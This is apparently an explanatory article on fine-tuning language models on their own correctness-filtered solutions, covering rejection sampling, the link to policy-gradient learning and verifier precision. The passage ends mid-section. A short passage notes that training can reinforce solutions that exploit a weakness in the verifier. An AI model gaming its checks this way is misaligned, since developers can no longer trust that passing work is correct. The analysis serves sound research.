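# Filtering a Model's Own Training Data by Correctness: When It Beats Partly Correct or Unfiltered Data

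## Verified, partly correct and unfiltered self-generated data

Developers often train a language model on text it wrote itself. When a computer can check the answers, as in school mathematics or programming exercises, they commonly sample many solutions from the model, check each one and filter by correctness, which means discarding the wrong ones. They then fine-tune the model on the rest, training it further on this smaller, chosen set. Developers could instead train on everything the model wrote, or filter less strictly and keep partly correct solutions.

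Filtering by correctness usually helps. In one of the cleaner tests, *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that solved 20.4% of held-out programming problems after light preparation. In each run, they trained it on 1,300 of its own programs and the same reference solutions. Programs that passed all their tests raised its score to 25.5%. Programs that passed at least half of their tests, but not all, added about two points. Failing programs that merely had valid syntax added nothing.

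Training on unchecked outputs can also help. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) reports that a larger model's score on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3% after it trained on its own raw samples. So the gain from filtering depends mainly on how often the model was right to begin with, how often the check is wrong, how many training problems still have a solution after filtering, and what the developer would otherwise have trained on.

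### One problem, eight candidates

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, ran a simple version of the loop on GSM8K, a standard set of school math word problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. The model wrote eight solutions to each training problem, a rule selected which to keep, and fine-tuning made the model more likely to produce the kept solutions. The updated model then wrote eight new solutions to each problem. Each pass of sampling, filtering and training is called a round.

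*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this GSM8K problem as its example. Bella buys stamps in three designs. She gets 11 with snowflakes, her truck stamps outnumber those by 9, and she buys 13 fewer rose stamps than truck stamps. The model has to find the total. She buys 20 truck stamps and 7 rose stamps, so the answer is 11 + 20 + 7 = 38.

Each sampled solution, before any check, is a candidate. The eight candidates below are illustrative, though the muddled one has a real counterpart.

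| Final answer | What the candidate does | 20 trucks? | 7 roses? | Total 38? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Finds 20 and 7, then adds | yes | yes | yes |
| 38 | Does the same sums in other words | yes | yes | yes |
| 38 | Notices that roses are 4 fewer than snowflakes, then adds | yes | yes | yes |
| 38 | Muddles the algebra and lands on 38 anyway | yes | yes | yes |
| 37 | Has the right counts, slips in the last addition | yes | yes | no |
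| 27 | Has the right counts, forgets the snowflakes | yes | yes | no |
| 64 | Reads "13 fewer" as "13 more" | yes | no | no |
| 16 | Takes the truck stamps to be 9, gets minus 4 roses | no | no | no |

Unfiltered data means keeping all eight candidates, though in practice developers tend to draw a random subset. Zhang's unfiltered arm kept one random candidate per problem, which would be wrong half the time for the problem about Bella's stamps.

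A strict filter with an answer key keeps the four candidates that end in 38, including the muddled one. The appendix by Costello and colleagues has a real example of such a solution. The smallest Llama model derives that Bella has 26 snowflake stamps, states that the problem gives 11, writes that 20 + 7 − 4 = 37, and ends with 38, which an answer key accepts.

Keeping partly correct solutions requires a measure of how correct each one is. Programming problems provide one because each comes with several unit tests, which run the program on a known input and check its output. For Bella's stamps, the three yes/no columns can stand in for tests. For their partial arm, Zhou and colleagues kept solutions that passed at least half the tests but not all, a rule that would keep only two of the eight candidates, those that answer 37 and 27. Costello and colleagues tried "soft pruning", which keeps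 any solution that passes at least one test and would drop only the candidate that answers 16. Both rules are said to produce partly correct data, so anyone comparing studies of partial filtering should first check which rule each study used.

### Terms of art

The verifier decides whether a candidate is correct, and the filter is the rule for keeping or discarding the candidate based on that verdict. Filtering is also called pruning. The obvious verifier is an answer key or a set of unit tests. Without a key, a vote among the candidates can also serve as the verifier, and here it would pick 38, the most common answer. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the model checks its own solutions through a series of prompts.

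The solve rate is the share of candidates that are correct, here four in eight if only the final answer matters. Yield is the share that passes the filter, which is four in eight with the answer key and seven in eight with soft pruning.

Verifiers make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, such as the muddled solution if being correct requires sound reasoning. A false negative is a correct candidate that the verifier rejects, for example because the model wrote "thirty-eight" and the program accepts only digits. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are truly correct, and recall is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts. Suppose only the three soundly reasoned solutions count as correct. The answer key then has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/3. If the model had spelled out the number in one of the sound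 solutions, both would drop to 2/3.

Coverage of the training set is the share of training problems with at least one accepted candidate. It differs from yield because a model can produce thousands of accepted solutions to easy problems and none to hard ones.

Zhang's comparison is not count-matched, so the arms differ in the number of training examples as well as their quality. In round 1, 46,836 solutions passed the answer check, while the unfiltered arm had 7,473. After that round, the filtered model scored 84.8% and the unfiltered model scored 82.1%. Some of that gap may come from the sixfold difference in the amount of data.

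Most studies of such loops report their results as pass@k, the share of test problems that the model solves with at least one of k samples. With k = 1 this is plain accuracy. With k = 20 the model has twenty tries at each problem, and one success is enough. Drawing exactly k samples and looking for a success gives a noisy number, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) proposed drawing a larger number n, counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that a random k of the n would include a correct one:

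pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and the reported figure is the average over all test problems. If Bella's stamps were a test problem, with n = 8 and c = 4, pass@1 would be 0.5 and pass@2 would be 1 − 6/28, or about 0.79. pass@5 would be 1 because only four candidates are wrong.

pass@1 measures how reliably the model gets a problem right, while pass@20 or pass@50 is closer to measuring whether it can solve the problem at all. Costello and colleagues ran four rounds on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Between the first and fourth rounds, pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 52.5% to 57.6%, while pass@20 rose only from 83.0% to 83.2%. The later rounds made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but hardly increased the number it could solve.

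### How filtering became the default, 2022–2023

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), treats generate-then-filter as the central mechanism of self-improvement and filter quality as its bottleneck. The practice developed in three papers, none of which reports a comparison with unfiltered samples.

STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", came first. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write a rationale (its step-by-step reasoning) and an answer for each training question. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer. Where the model failed, they asked again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new rationale reached that answer, they kept it too and deleted the hint from the training example. Each round of fine-tuning started again from the original model to avoid overfitting.

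On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the hints raised coverage from 69.7% of the training questions to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. GPT-J fine-tuned to give bare answers scored 60.0%, and GPT-J with worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning scored 36.6%. These results are good evidence that training on reasoning beats training on bare answers, but little evidence about the filter, since Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assumed that rationales with right answers are better than the rest. The filter was also loose on this test, since a blind guess among five options passes one time in five.

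Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written GSM8K solutions, sampled 100 candidates per training question from each model, and discarded those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation. They then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, so Bella's first two candidates would count as one. The 7-billion-parameter model produced 53.3 correct solutions per question but only 5.25 distinct ones.

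Adding these to the human solutions raised that model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The baseline used the human solutions alone, roughly 7,400 examples against 47,000, so the new data added text and variety as well as a correctness check. Variety seems to have mattered more than volume. Keeping all 400,000 or so correct solutions, including repeats, gave worse results than keeping only the distinct ones for three of the four models tested both ways. A 33-billion-parameter model, which got almost nine in ten candidate solutions right but found only 2.78 distinct routes per question, gained nothing.

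In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) repeated the recipe over several rounds with Google's PaLM 2 models and called the method ReST-EM. In each round, they sampled 32 candidates per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem, scored each as right or wrong, kept at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the set, and fine-tuned the base model again. Mathematics scores kept rising over several rounds. Most of the gain in programming came in the first round, and scores fell in later rounds, which they attributed to overfitting on a small set of problems.

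Singh and colleagues again used fine-tuning on human-written solutions as the baseline. Comparing many model-written solutions per question with one human-written solution would be unfair, so they also took about 5,000 questions and trained on one solution to each, written either by a person or by the model. Training on the model's solutions still gave better results. But both sets contained only correct solutions, so the experiment varied who wrote them and not whether they were correct. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from solutions close to what it already writes. If so, its wrong solutions would have the same advantage, and a win over human data can't show that filtering caused the improvement.

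Separating the two takes a fourth arm of unchecked samples, and Costello and colleagues supply one. Gemma-2-2B started at 41.9% on GSM8K:

| Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned on 2,000 solutions | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| Human-written | 45.5% | 83.0% |
| Its own, unchecked | 45.1% | 71.6% |
| Its own, checked against the answer key | 52.5% | 83.0% |

Training on the model's own unchecked solutions gave no better pass@1 than training on human solutions, while keeping only the correct ones raised it by about seven points. Training on the unchecked solutions also left pass@20 lower than before training. These results come from a single small model and 500 test questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the three earlier papers lack this comparison, and without it their gains can't be attributed to the filter.

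### Whose solutions

Self-generated data are solutions sampled from the model that is trained on them. After the first round, STaR and ReST-EM train the base model on solutions sampled from a fine-tuned version of it, and these solutions still count as self-generated. Solutions from a different, usually stronger model are teacher-generated, and training on them is a form of distillation.

Papers often conflate self-generated data with data from other models. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) cites Yuan and colleagues for rejection-sampling fine-tuning but describes the method as sampling from a teacher model such as GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues sampled from their own fine-tuned LLaMA models. They also pooled solutions from four models of different sizes, which produced their best-known result, 49.3% for the smallest LLaMA. That is 13.4 points higher than with human data alone.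 The model's own samples account for 5.8 of those points, and the rest required solutions from the other models, some of them larger.

Whether a model trains on its own solutions or a larger model's can matter. Singh and colleagues got a better small PaLM 2 by training it on the large PaLM 2's solutions than on its own, and they think the likely reason is that the large model had solved more of the training questions. Costello and colleagues found little difference with checked data. With 2,000 examples, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma scored 54.0% when trained on solutions from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 52.5% when trained on its own. With 4,000 examples, it scored 53.1% with the larger model's solutions and 54.8% with its own.

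They also conclude that the larger model's data are far better when the data are unchecked, but their programming results support this only weakly. With 5,000 unchecked examples, the larger model's data gave a lower pass@1 (0.67% against 0.90%) but a higher pass@50 (9.29% against 6.42%). The test had 140 problems, so the pass@50 gap amounts to four problems.

Wrong solutions from a stronger model are probably more useful for training than a model's own, because they contain steps the student seldom or never writes, while its own mistakes are things it already writes. A finding that incorrect teacher solutions are worth keeping therefore doesn't carry over to a model training on its own output. Likewise, if a model gets worse when repeatedly trained on its own unchecked output, that isn't evidence that a teacher's data need the same filter.

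## How a correctness filter changes what the model learns

Training a model on an unfiltered sample of its own solutions teaches it nothing on average, because the sample contains correct and incorrect solutions in the proportions the model already produces. A correctness filter raises the share of correct solutions, and the more it raises that share, the more strongly training pushes the model towards them.

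Suppose a toy model can give only two responses to the question about Bella's stamps, one right and one wrong. It has a single adjustable number, z, which sets the solve rate p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so raising z raises p. Fine-tuning on an example makes it more likely by moving z in proportion to the slope, with respect to z, of the logarithm of the example's probability. The slope of log p is 1 − p, so each right example pushes z up in proportion to 1 − p. The slope of log(1 − p) is −p, so each wrong example pushes z down in proportion to p.

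Let p be 0.2 and take ten samples. The two right ones push up by 0.8 each, 1.6 in all. The eight wrong ones push down by 0.2 each, which is also 1.6, and z stays where it was. More generally, if a share q of the training examples is right, the average push is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

Training pushes the model toward correct solutions with a strength of q − p, where q is the share of correct solutions in the training data and p is the share in the model's own output. Unfiltered data has q equal to p on average, so the average push is zero, while a perfect filter raises q to 1 and gives a push of 1 − p.

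### Why raw samples cancel out

A real language model has billions of parameters and can write a vast number of different solutions y to a problem, each with some probability π(y). Supervised fine-tuning moves the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(y), the direction in which the log-probability of the training example rises fastest. Averaged over the solutions that the model itself writes, this gradient is

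E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The derivative of log π(y) is the derivative of π(y) divided by π(y). The model writes y with probability π(y), so averaging over its outputs multiplies by π(y) and cancels the denominator. This leaves the sum of the derivatives of all the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* derives this for a single next token and calls naive self-training a fixed point.

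The cancellation works only if the probability of sampling a solution is the same as the probability that training adjusts. This requires sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, because temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, and truncation discards unlikely tokens. Developers often use other settings. Costello and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely and may be why the model they trained on unchecked samples gained three points of pass@1 but lost four of pass@20. The thirteen-point gain from unchecked samples in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation* also came from changing the temperature and truncation.

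Changing the prompt has a similar effect. If a developer samples answers with helpful instructions or worked examples in the prompt, then trains on those answers with only the question in the prompt, the model learns to do without help what it could already do with help. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined a method in which a model imitates a copy of itself that has the reference solution in its prompt. The reference solution barely changed the copy's token probabilities. Much more of the gain came from running the copy, but not the model in training, in "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering.

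That leaves selection and chance. The gradient is zero only on average, and any finite batch of samples gives it a random direction. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that the variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the number of samples. If the developer keeps drawing fresh samples and training on them, the parameters drift with no preferred direction, but the expected entropy (the variety of the model's output) still falls under a technical condition on the shape of the entropy function. The same is predicted if the developer trains the model away from every sample instead of towards it. A single run on raw samples can therefore make the model slightly better or worse by chance, while a long series of such runs tends to make its output less varied.

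### Filtering as reinforcement learning

Now give each solution a reward R(y), which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The solve rate p is the total probability of the right solutions, and the same cancellation gives

E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)] = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = ∇p

The left side is what a developer computes, on average, by sampling solutions, discarding the wrong ones and fine-tuning on the rest, since giving a solution zero weight is the same as deleting it. The right side is the direction in which the solve rate rises fastest. Davis and Recht (2025) set out this identity in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* It is the basis of REINFORCE, Williams's 1992 reinforcement-learning algorithm. Gradients of expected reward like this one are called policy gradients.

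Most reinforcement learning also subtracts a baseline from the reward, usually the average reward over a group of samples. With a baseline of p, correct solutions get a weight of 1 − p and wrong ones a weight of −p. Updates from the model's unfiltered samples average to zero, so subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update, but it makes each step less noisy. The first step of fine-tuning on correct samples is therefore reinforcement learning without a baseline.

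Costello and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion with a less rigorous argument. They give right solutions a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. They argue that errors in mathematics are localised, and from this they assume that the gradients of a right and a wrong solution are equal and opposite at the steps where the two differ. Training towards the right solution and away from the wrong one then gives twice the gradient of the right solution alone, which is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning on correct data.

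The conclusion survives but the assumption does not. Let G₊ be the average gradient of the right solutions and G₋ that of the wrong ones. Since raw samples cancel out, pG₊ + (1 − p)G₋ = 0, and so

G₋ = −(p / (1 − p)) · G₊

The average gradients of right and wrong solutions point in opposite directions, but they are the same size only when the model is right half the time. The average gradient of wrong solutions is one nineteenth the size of that of right ones at a solve rate of 0.05, and four times as large at 0.8. One more wrong solution therefore carries little information on a problem the model nearly always gets wrong, but a lot on a problem it rarely gets wrong. Using a reward of ±1 instead of 0 or 1 doubles the expected gradient, whether or not individual errors mirror right solutions. If R is the 0 or 1 reward and p is the solve rate, the ±1 reward is 2R − 1. The constant −1 adds nothing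 to the expected gradient, which is therefore 2∇p.

The identity holds for any weight, including one that a developer applies by accident. *SPECTRUM* (2026) notes that the zero-gradient result assumes the log-probability of the whole sequence, and that dividing by the length of each example can break it. If 1/length replaces R, the expected gradient becomes the gradient of the average of 1/length, which pushes the model towards shorter solutions whether or not they are right. This effect alone could account for a change after training on unchecked data.

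#### How much each problem counts

With more than one problem, the details of the filter decide which problems matter most. If a developer pools every accepted solution, the average step raises the mean solve rate across problems. If instead each problem has the same total weight, however many of its candidates passed, the average step raises the logarithm of the solve rate, whose gradient is ∇p/p. Davis and Recht work out the version with a fixed number M of candidates per problem, skipping problems with none accepted. Their result implies that each problem's ∇p has the weight

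(1 − (1 − p)^M) / p

With eight candidates, a problem with a solve rate of 0.05 gets a weight of 6.7 and one with a solve rate of 0.8 gets 1.25. Pooling gives both a weight of 1. Capping the number of accepted solutions per problem, as Singh and colleagues did, falls in between.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) favours the logarithm of the solve rate because it treats questions more evenly and doesn't neglect hard ones. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any scaling to the plain solve rate, since all of them have the same optimum, a model that is always right. But real training runs stop well short of that optimum, so the choice probably matters in practice, and neither argument settles which is better.

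#### After the first step

The match with reinforcement learning is exact only while the model being trained is the one that wrote the samples, so after one update the samples are slightly stale. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, measured how much this hurts. In each iteration they sampled four solutions to each of 1,024 mathematics problems and fine-tuned on the correct ones in several small steps. They compared this method with GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method that subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's spread.

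| Average accuracy on three mathematics tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| The same, corrected for stale samples | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

The correction weights each token by how much more likely the current model is to write it than the older model was, up to a cap. Plain filtering improved Qwen by 28.7 points, compared with 32.7 for GRPO, and the correction closed nearly all of that gap. These runs drew new samples at every iteration. If a developer samples once and then trains on the whole set, the model moves further from the one that wrote the samples, so the outdated samples may reduce the gain more.

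### What an imperfect verifier lets through

If a developer trains on the filtered data until the model reproduces it perfectly, the model's solve rate on those problems equals the share of correct solutions in the data, which is the filter's precision. Precision therefore caps the solve rate one round can reach on the training problems, just as it sets the initial push in the toy model.

It depends on three numbers: the solve rate p, the recall t (also called the true positive rate) and the false positive rate f (the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts). Of all candidates, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. So

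precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If only sound reasoning counts as correct, the answer key on Bella's stamps has p = 3/8, t = 1 and f = 1/5. The formula then gives 3/4, the same as direct counting.

Here is a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 applied to 1,000 candidates from models of different strength:

| Solve rate p | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision | Precision − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
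| 0.05 | 45 | 95 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 180 | 80 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 720 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

The verifier is equally good in every row, but two thirds of what it accepts from the weakest model is wrong. That model makes so many mistakes that the tenth of them accepted by the verifier outnumber the accepted correct answers, even though nearly all correct answers are accepted. The strongest model's filtered data are almost all correct, but 80% were correct before filtering, so the filter improves this model's data least, and even a perfect filter could raise the correct fraction by only 0.2.

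Huang and colleagues measure how far a model's output is from its own correct solutions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence is log(1/p), where p is the solve rate, so it falls from 3.0 at a solve rate of 0.05 to 0.22 at 0.8. Yuan and colleagues' largest LLaMA fits this pattern, since it was mostly right already and gained nothing from filtering, although a lack of variety among its solutions may also explain the result.

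#### When precision beats the solve rate

Subtracting p from the formula and tidying up gives

precision − p = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If the model gets the problem right sometimes but not always, everything on the right is positive except possibly t − f, so precision exceeds p exactly when t exceeds f. A verifier can be wrong very often and still improve the data, as long as it accepts right solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones. If it accepts both at the same rate, filtering only shrinks the data set.

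The same threshold applies to reinforcement learning. When the gradient is averaged over everything the verifier accepts, correct solutions contribute t∇p and wrong ones contribute −f∇p, for a total of (t − f)∇p. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, find the factor t − f in several analyses of noisy rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested how its sign affects training by adding artificial errors to the verdicts while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with GRPO. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when t − f was positive and fell when it was negative.

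The sign of t − f settles the direction, but precision depends on the ratio of t to f, which is clearer when the formula is written in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (p / (1 − p)) · (t / f)

A filter that passes 90% of right solutions (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1) multiplies the odds that a solution is right by nine, for any model. Raising t to 1 would increase the multiplier only to ten, while cutting f to 0.01 would increase it to ninety. For the model with a solve rate of 0.05, that cut in f would raise precision from 0.32 to 0.83. A developer with a weak model should therefore work on rejecting wrong solutions before trying to keep more right ones, at least until so few solutions pass that little is left to train on.

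Adhinarta and colleagues prove that if a model is fine-tuned on samples from a copy of itself that favours right solutions over wrong ones by any fixed factor, the average first step for a single problem points in the same direction as the policy gradient. Sampling through a leaky filter is equivalent to sampling from such a copy, with t/f as the factor, so on average the leak makes the step smaller without changing its direction. This requires the wrong solutions that get through to be a random sample of all the wrong ones. Solutions that pass half their tests are not a random sample, and neither are those that exploit a particular weakness in the verifier. Training can reinforce this kind of exploit from round to round.

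Gains have also appeared where the algebra predicts none. A verifier that flips a coin has t = f = 0.5 and leaves precision equal to p. Yet *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning with coin-flip rewards improved mathematics scores in the Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ model families. One earlier explanation was that clipping, a cap on the size of updates, favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Chen and colleagues show that clipping alone gives no useful learning signal. They also cite a 2025 study by Oertell and others that found no consistent gain and attributed the earlier reported gains to details of training and evaluation. The dispute is unresolved, but it is a good reason to compare a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data, and not only with the model before training.

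### From training problems to new ones

These derivations cover only the problems in the training set. A step that raises the solve rate on Bella's stamps also changes parameters the model uses for every other problem, and the algebra doesn't determine whether the change helps on those problems. The model might learn to keep track of several quantities at once, or only that the answer to this question is 38.

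A model can improve much more on its training problems than on unseen ones. Adhinarta and colleagues split LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, into one half for training and one for testing. They trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps with GRPO, where the only feedback was whether a program passed its tests. Its score rose by about 25 points on the training problems and by 3.7 on the unseen ones. They also tried SDPO, a self-distillation method that teaches the model to imitate a copy of itself whose prompt includes a successful solution and error messages. SDPO raised the training score almost as much, by 23 points, but lowered the score on unseen problems by 2.5.

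In Costello and colleagues' results, a model's room for improvement poorly predicts how much it improves. Each model below was trained for one round on its own checked GSM8K solutions. The last column is the gain in pass@1 divided by the largest possible gain.

| Model | Before | After | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 18.2% | 20.8% | 3% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 41.9% | 52.5% | 18% |
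| Gemma, 9 billion | 66.4% | 81.1% | 44% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 78.6% | 91.5% | 60% |

The weakest model gained the least from the filter, although it had the most room to improve. The strongest gained almost 13 points, although relatively few of its solutions were wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 6,000 examples and the others on 2,000. The test also required answers to match the key exactly, including its format, so some of the gains may come from learning to format answers, which a capable model can learn from a few examples.

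## Keeping solutions that pass every test, some tests or none

The algebra gives the size of the push from filtered data on the training problems. To test whether a model also improves on new problems, experiments train copies of it on its verified, partly correct or unchecked solutions. In most of these experiments, the copy trained on fully verified solutions had the highest pass@1. Its lead over the copy trained on unchecked solutions ranged from one or two points to about seven.

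### A small model on school mathematics and contest programming

When Costello and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on 2,000 GSM8K solutions, checked data raised its pass@1 about seven points more than unchecked data did. They also varied the amount of data, drawing the model's own solutions from ten samples per training problem. Each cell below gives pass@1 and then pass@20, in percent. The model scored 41.9 / 76.0 before training.

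| Training examples | Its own, checked | Its own, unchecked | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.6 / 81.8 | – | – |
| 2,000 | 52.5 / 83.0 | 45.1 / 71.6 | 45.5 / 83.0 |
| 4,000 | 54.8 / 82.6 | – | 44.3 / 83.4 |
| 6,000 | 51.6 / 81.0 | 44.6 / 71.0 | 44.0 / 85.6 |

Filtered data kept its seven-point lead at 6,000 examples, and tripling the unfiltered data did not improve results. More filtered data helped up to 4,000 examples and then hurt. Results with filtered data varied by about four points across sizes, more than half the effect of the filter, so a study that compared filtered and unfiltered datasets of different sizes could easily misjudge the filter.

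Costello and colleagues write that training on unpruned data led to "deteriorated performance". That is true when the model gets twenty tries per question (pass@20), where it solved 22 fewer of the 500 test questions, but its accuracy on a single try (pass@1) rose by 3.2 points. Whether the unpruned data did harm therefore depends on how many tries the developer can run per question when the model is in use.

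Some of the filter's seven points may again come from formatting, if the filter removed badly formatted solutions along with wrong ones.

Their programming comparison provides little evidence because it tested Gemma-2-2B on 140 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, and fewer than 1% of the model's attempts succeeded.

| Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned on | pass@1 | pass@50 | Problems solved within 50 tries |
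|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90% | 5.70% | 8 |
| 1,000 unchecked programs | 0.85% | 5.70% | 8 |
| 1,000 that pass every test | 0.84% | 7.14% | 10 |
| 1,000 that pass at least one test | 0.70% | 8.57% | 12 |
| 6,000 that pass every test | 0.66% | 8.57% | 12 |

Costello and colleagues conclude that the partial filter, which they call "soft pruning", increases diversity. Their evidence is that the model solved 12 problems with the partial filter and 10 with the strict one, but the strict filter also reached 12 with more data. None of the first-round models had a higher pass@1 than the model before training. If they drew 50 programs per problem, the two filters' pass@1 scores differ by about ten programs out of 7,000. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

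The partial filter was also very loose. Many contest problems have yes-or-no answers, and a program that always prints "no" will pass some of their tests.

### Three filters, 1,300 programs each

Zhou and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison. They briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 reference solutions to introductory problems from APPS, a public collection of programming problems with unit tests, then sampled eight programs from it for each of 1,500 training problems. For 527 of the problems, at least one program passed every test.

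They assembled the three sets of 1,300 programs from this pool: strict (every test passed), partial (at least half but not all) and lenient (valid syntax, but at least one test failed). They trained on each set with eight random seeds and tested every resulting model on 470 new problems.

| Training set | pass@1 | Change in points | pass@8 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 20.4% | – | 41.5% | – |
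| Strict | 25.5% | +5.15 | 44.8% | +3.32 |
| Partial | 22.5% | +2.11 | 41.0% | −0.46 |
| Lenient | 20.3% | −0.10 | 38.3% | −3.16 |

The strict set gave the best result with every seed. It also raised pass@8, so the gain in reliability didn't come from losing problems the model could solve only occasionally. On the 96 test problems that the starting model never solved, strict training gained 3.4 points. The partial set did not change pass@8, which is evidence against the idea that partly correct programs widen the range of problems a model can solve, although Zhou and colleagues' partial rule differs from Costello and colleagues'.

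The three sets cover different problems, which could affect the comparison. Programs that pass every test come mostly from problems that are easy for the model, and a model might learn more or less from easy problems whatever the quality of the solutions. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the 173 training problems that appear in all three sets. The strict filter still beat the partial one, by 3.3 points.

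A second worry is that the partial set is unrealistic, because a developer who accepts programs that pass half their tests would also accept those that pass all of them. When Zhou and colleagues added those programs to the partial set, the strict filter's lead shrank from about three points to 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 1.46, but it still led with all eight seeds. The smaller lead is the better estimate of what a developer loses by requiring programs to pass only half their tests, at least when both filters keep the same number of programs.

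The partial set contained no correct programs, yet it raised pass@1 about two fifths as much as the strict set did. A program that passes most of its tests probably reads the input properly and uses roughly the right method, so many of its lines could appear unchanged in a correct program. The average gradient of all wrong solutions points away from that of the right ones, but this may not hold for the nearly correct solutions that the partial filter selects.

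The lenient set excludes every correct program, so it isn't unfiltered data. Training the model only on its own failures did not improve pass@1 here, and it lowered pass@8.

### A check that almost everything passes

Zhou and colleagues also varied only the filter, but on a very different task. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to turn a one-paragraph brief for a video game into a complete project for Godot, an open-source game engine. One broken script is enough to stop a project from running. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 111 reference projects, then sampled eight new projects for each of their briefs, 888 in all.

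The strict check launches the project and rejects it if the engine reports any parsing, loading or resource error. It accepted 73 of the 888 projects. The loose check only opens the project and quits, and the engine can do that without reporting an error even when the scripts don't parse. It accepted 887.

Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates and kept at most two projects per brief, which left 67 projects that had passed the strict check. To compare sets of equal size, they also took 67 projects that had passed the loose check, 54 of which failed the strict one. They retrained the model on the reference projects plus one of these sets, then gave it 25 briefs for kinds of game absent from its training and measured how often its projects launched cleanly.

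| Added to the 111 reference projects | Projects that launch cleanly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| 67 that passed the strict check | 13.6% |
| 67 that passed the loose check | 8.6% |
| 67 copies of reference projects | 5.6% |

The loose filter produced none of the strict filter's gain. If the two filters were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 trials. Extra training on known-good projects doesn't explain the strict filter's success, since repeating the reference projects made the model worse.

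A project that launches may still be a poor answer to the brief. After one round with the strict check, the share of projects that launched and did what the brief asked rose from 5.0% to 7.4%, according to a blind judge that read only the brief and the code. Later rounds raised it further. The gain in working games was smaller than the gain in launches.

### What each wrong program costs

The three-filter comparison changes the kind of wrong program as well as the number. To isolate precision, Zhou and colleagues built a clean set of 1,300 programs that passed every test. They then replaced an eighth, a quarter, a half or three quarters of these with failing programs for the same problems. They trained on each mixture with 23 random seeds and again tested on 470 new problems. The gains came out almost exactly proportional to precision:

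| Precision of the training set | Gain in pass@1 (points) | Precision × 7.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | +6.32 | 6.47 |
| 0.75 | +5.37 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | +3.59 | 3.69 |
| 0.25 | +1.89 | 1.85 |

When half the data was correct, the gain was half that of clean data. The rule also held in a replication. Zhou and colleagues fixed their analysis on 150 of the 470 test problems before adding the other 320, and the gains on those 320 alone were +7.77, +6.66, +5.63, +3.82 and +2.05. Raising precision from 0.875 to 1 still added about a point, so there is no sign of a threshold above which further cleaning stops helping.

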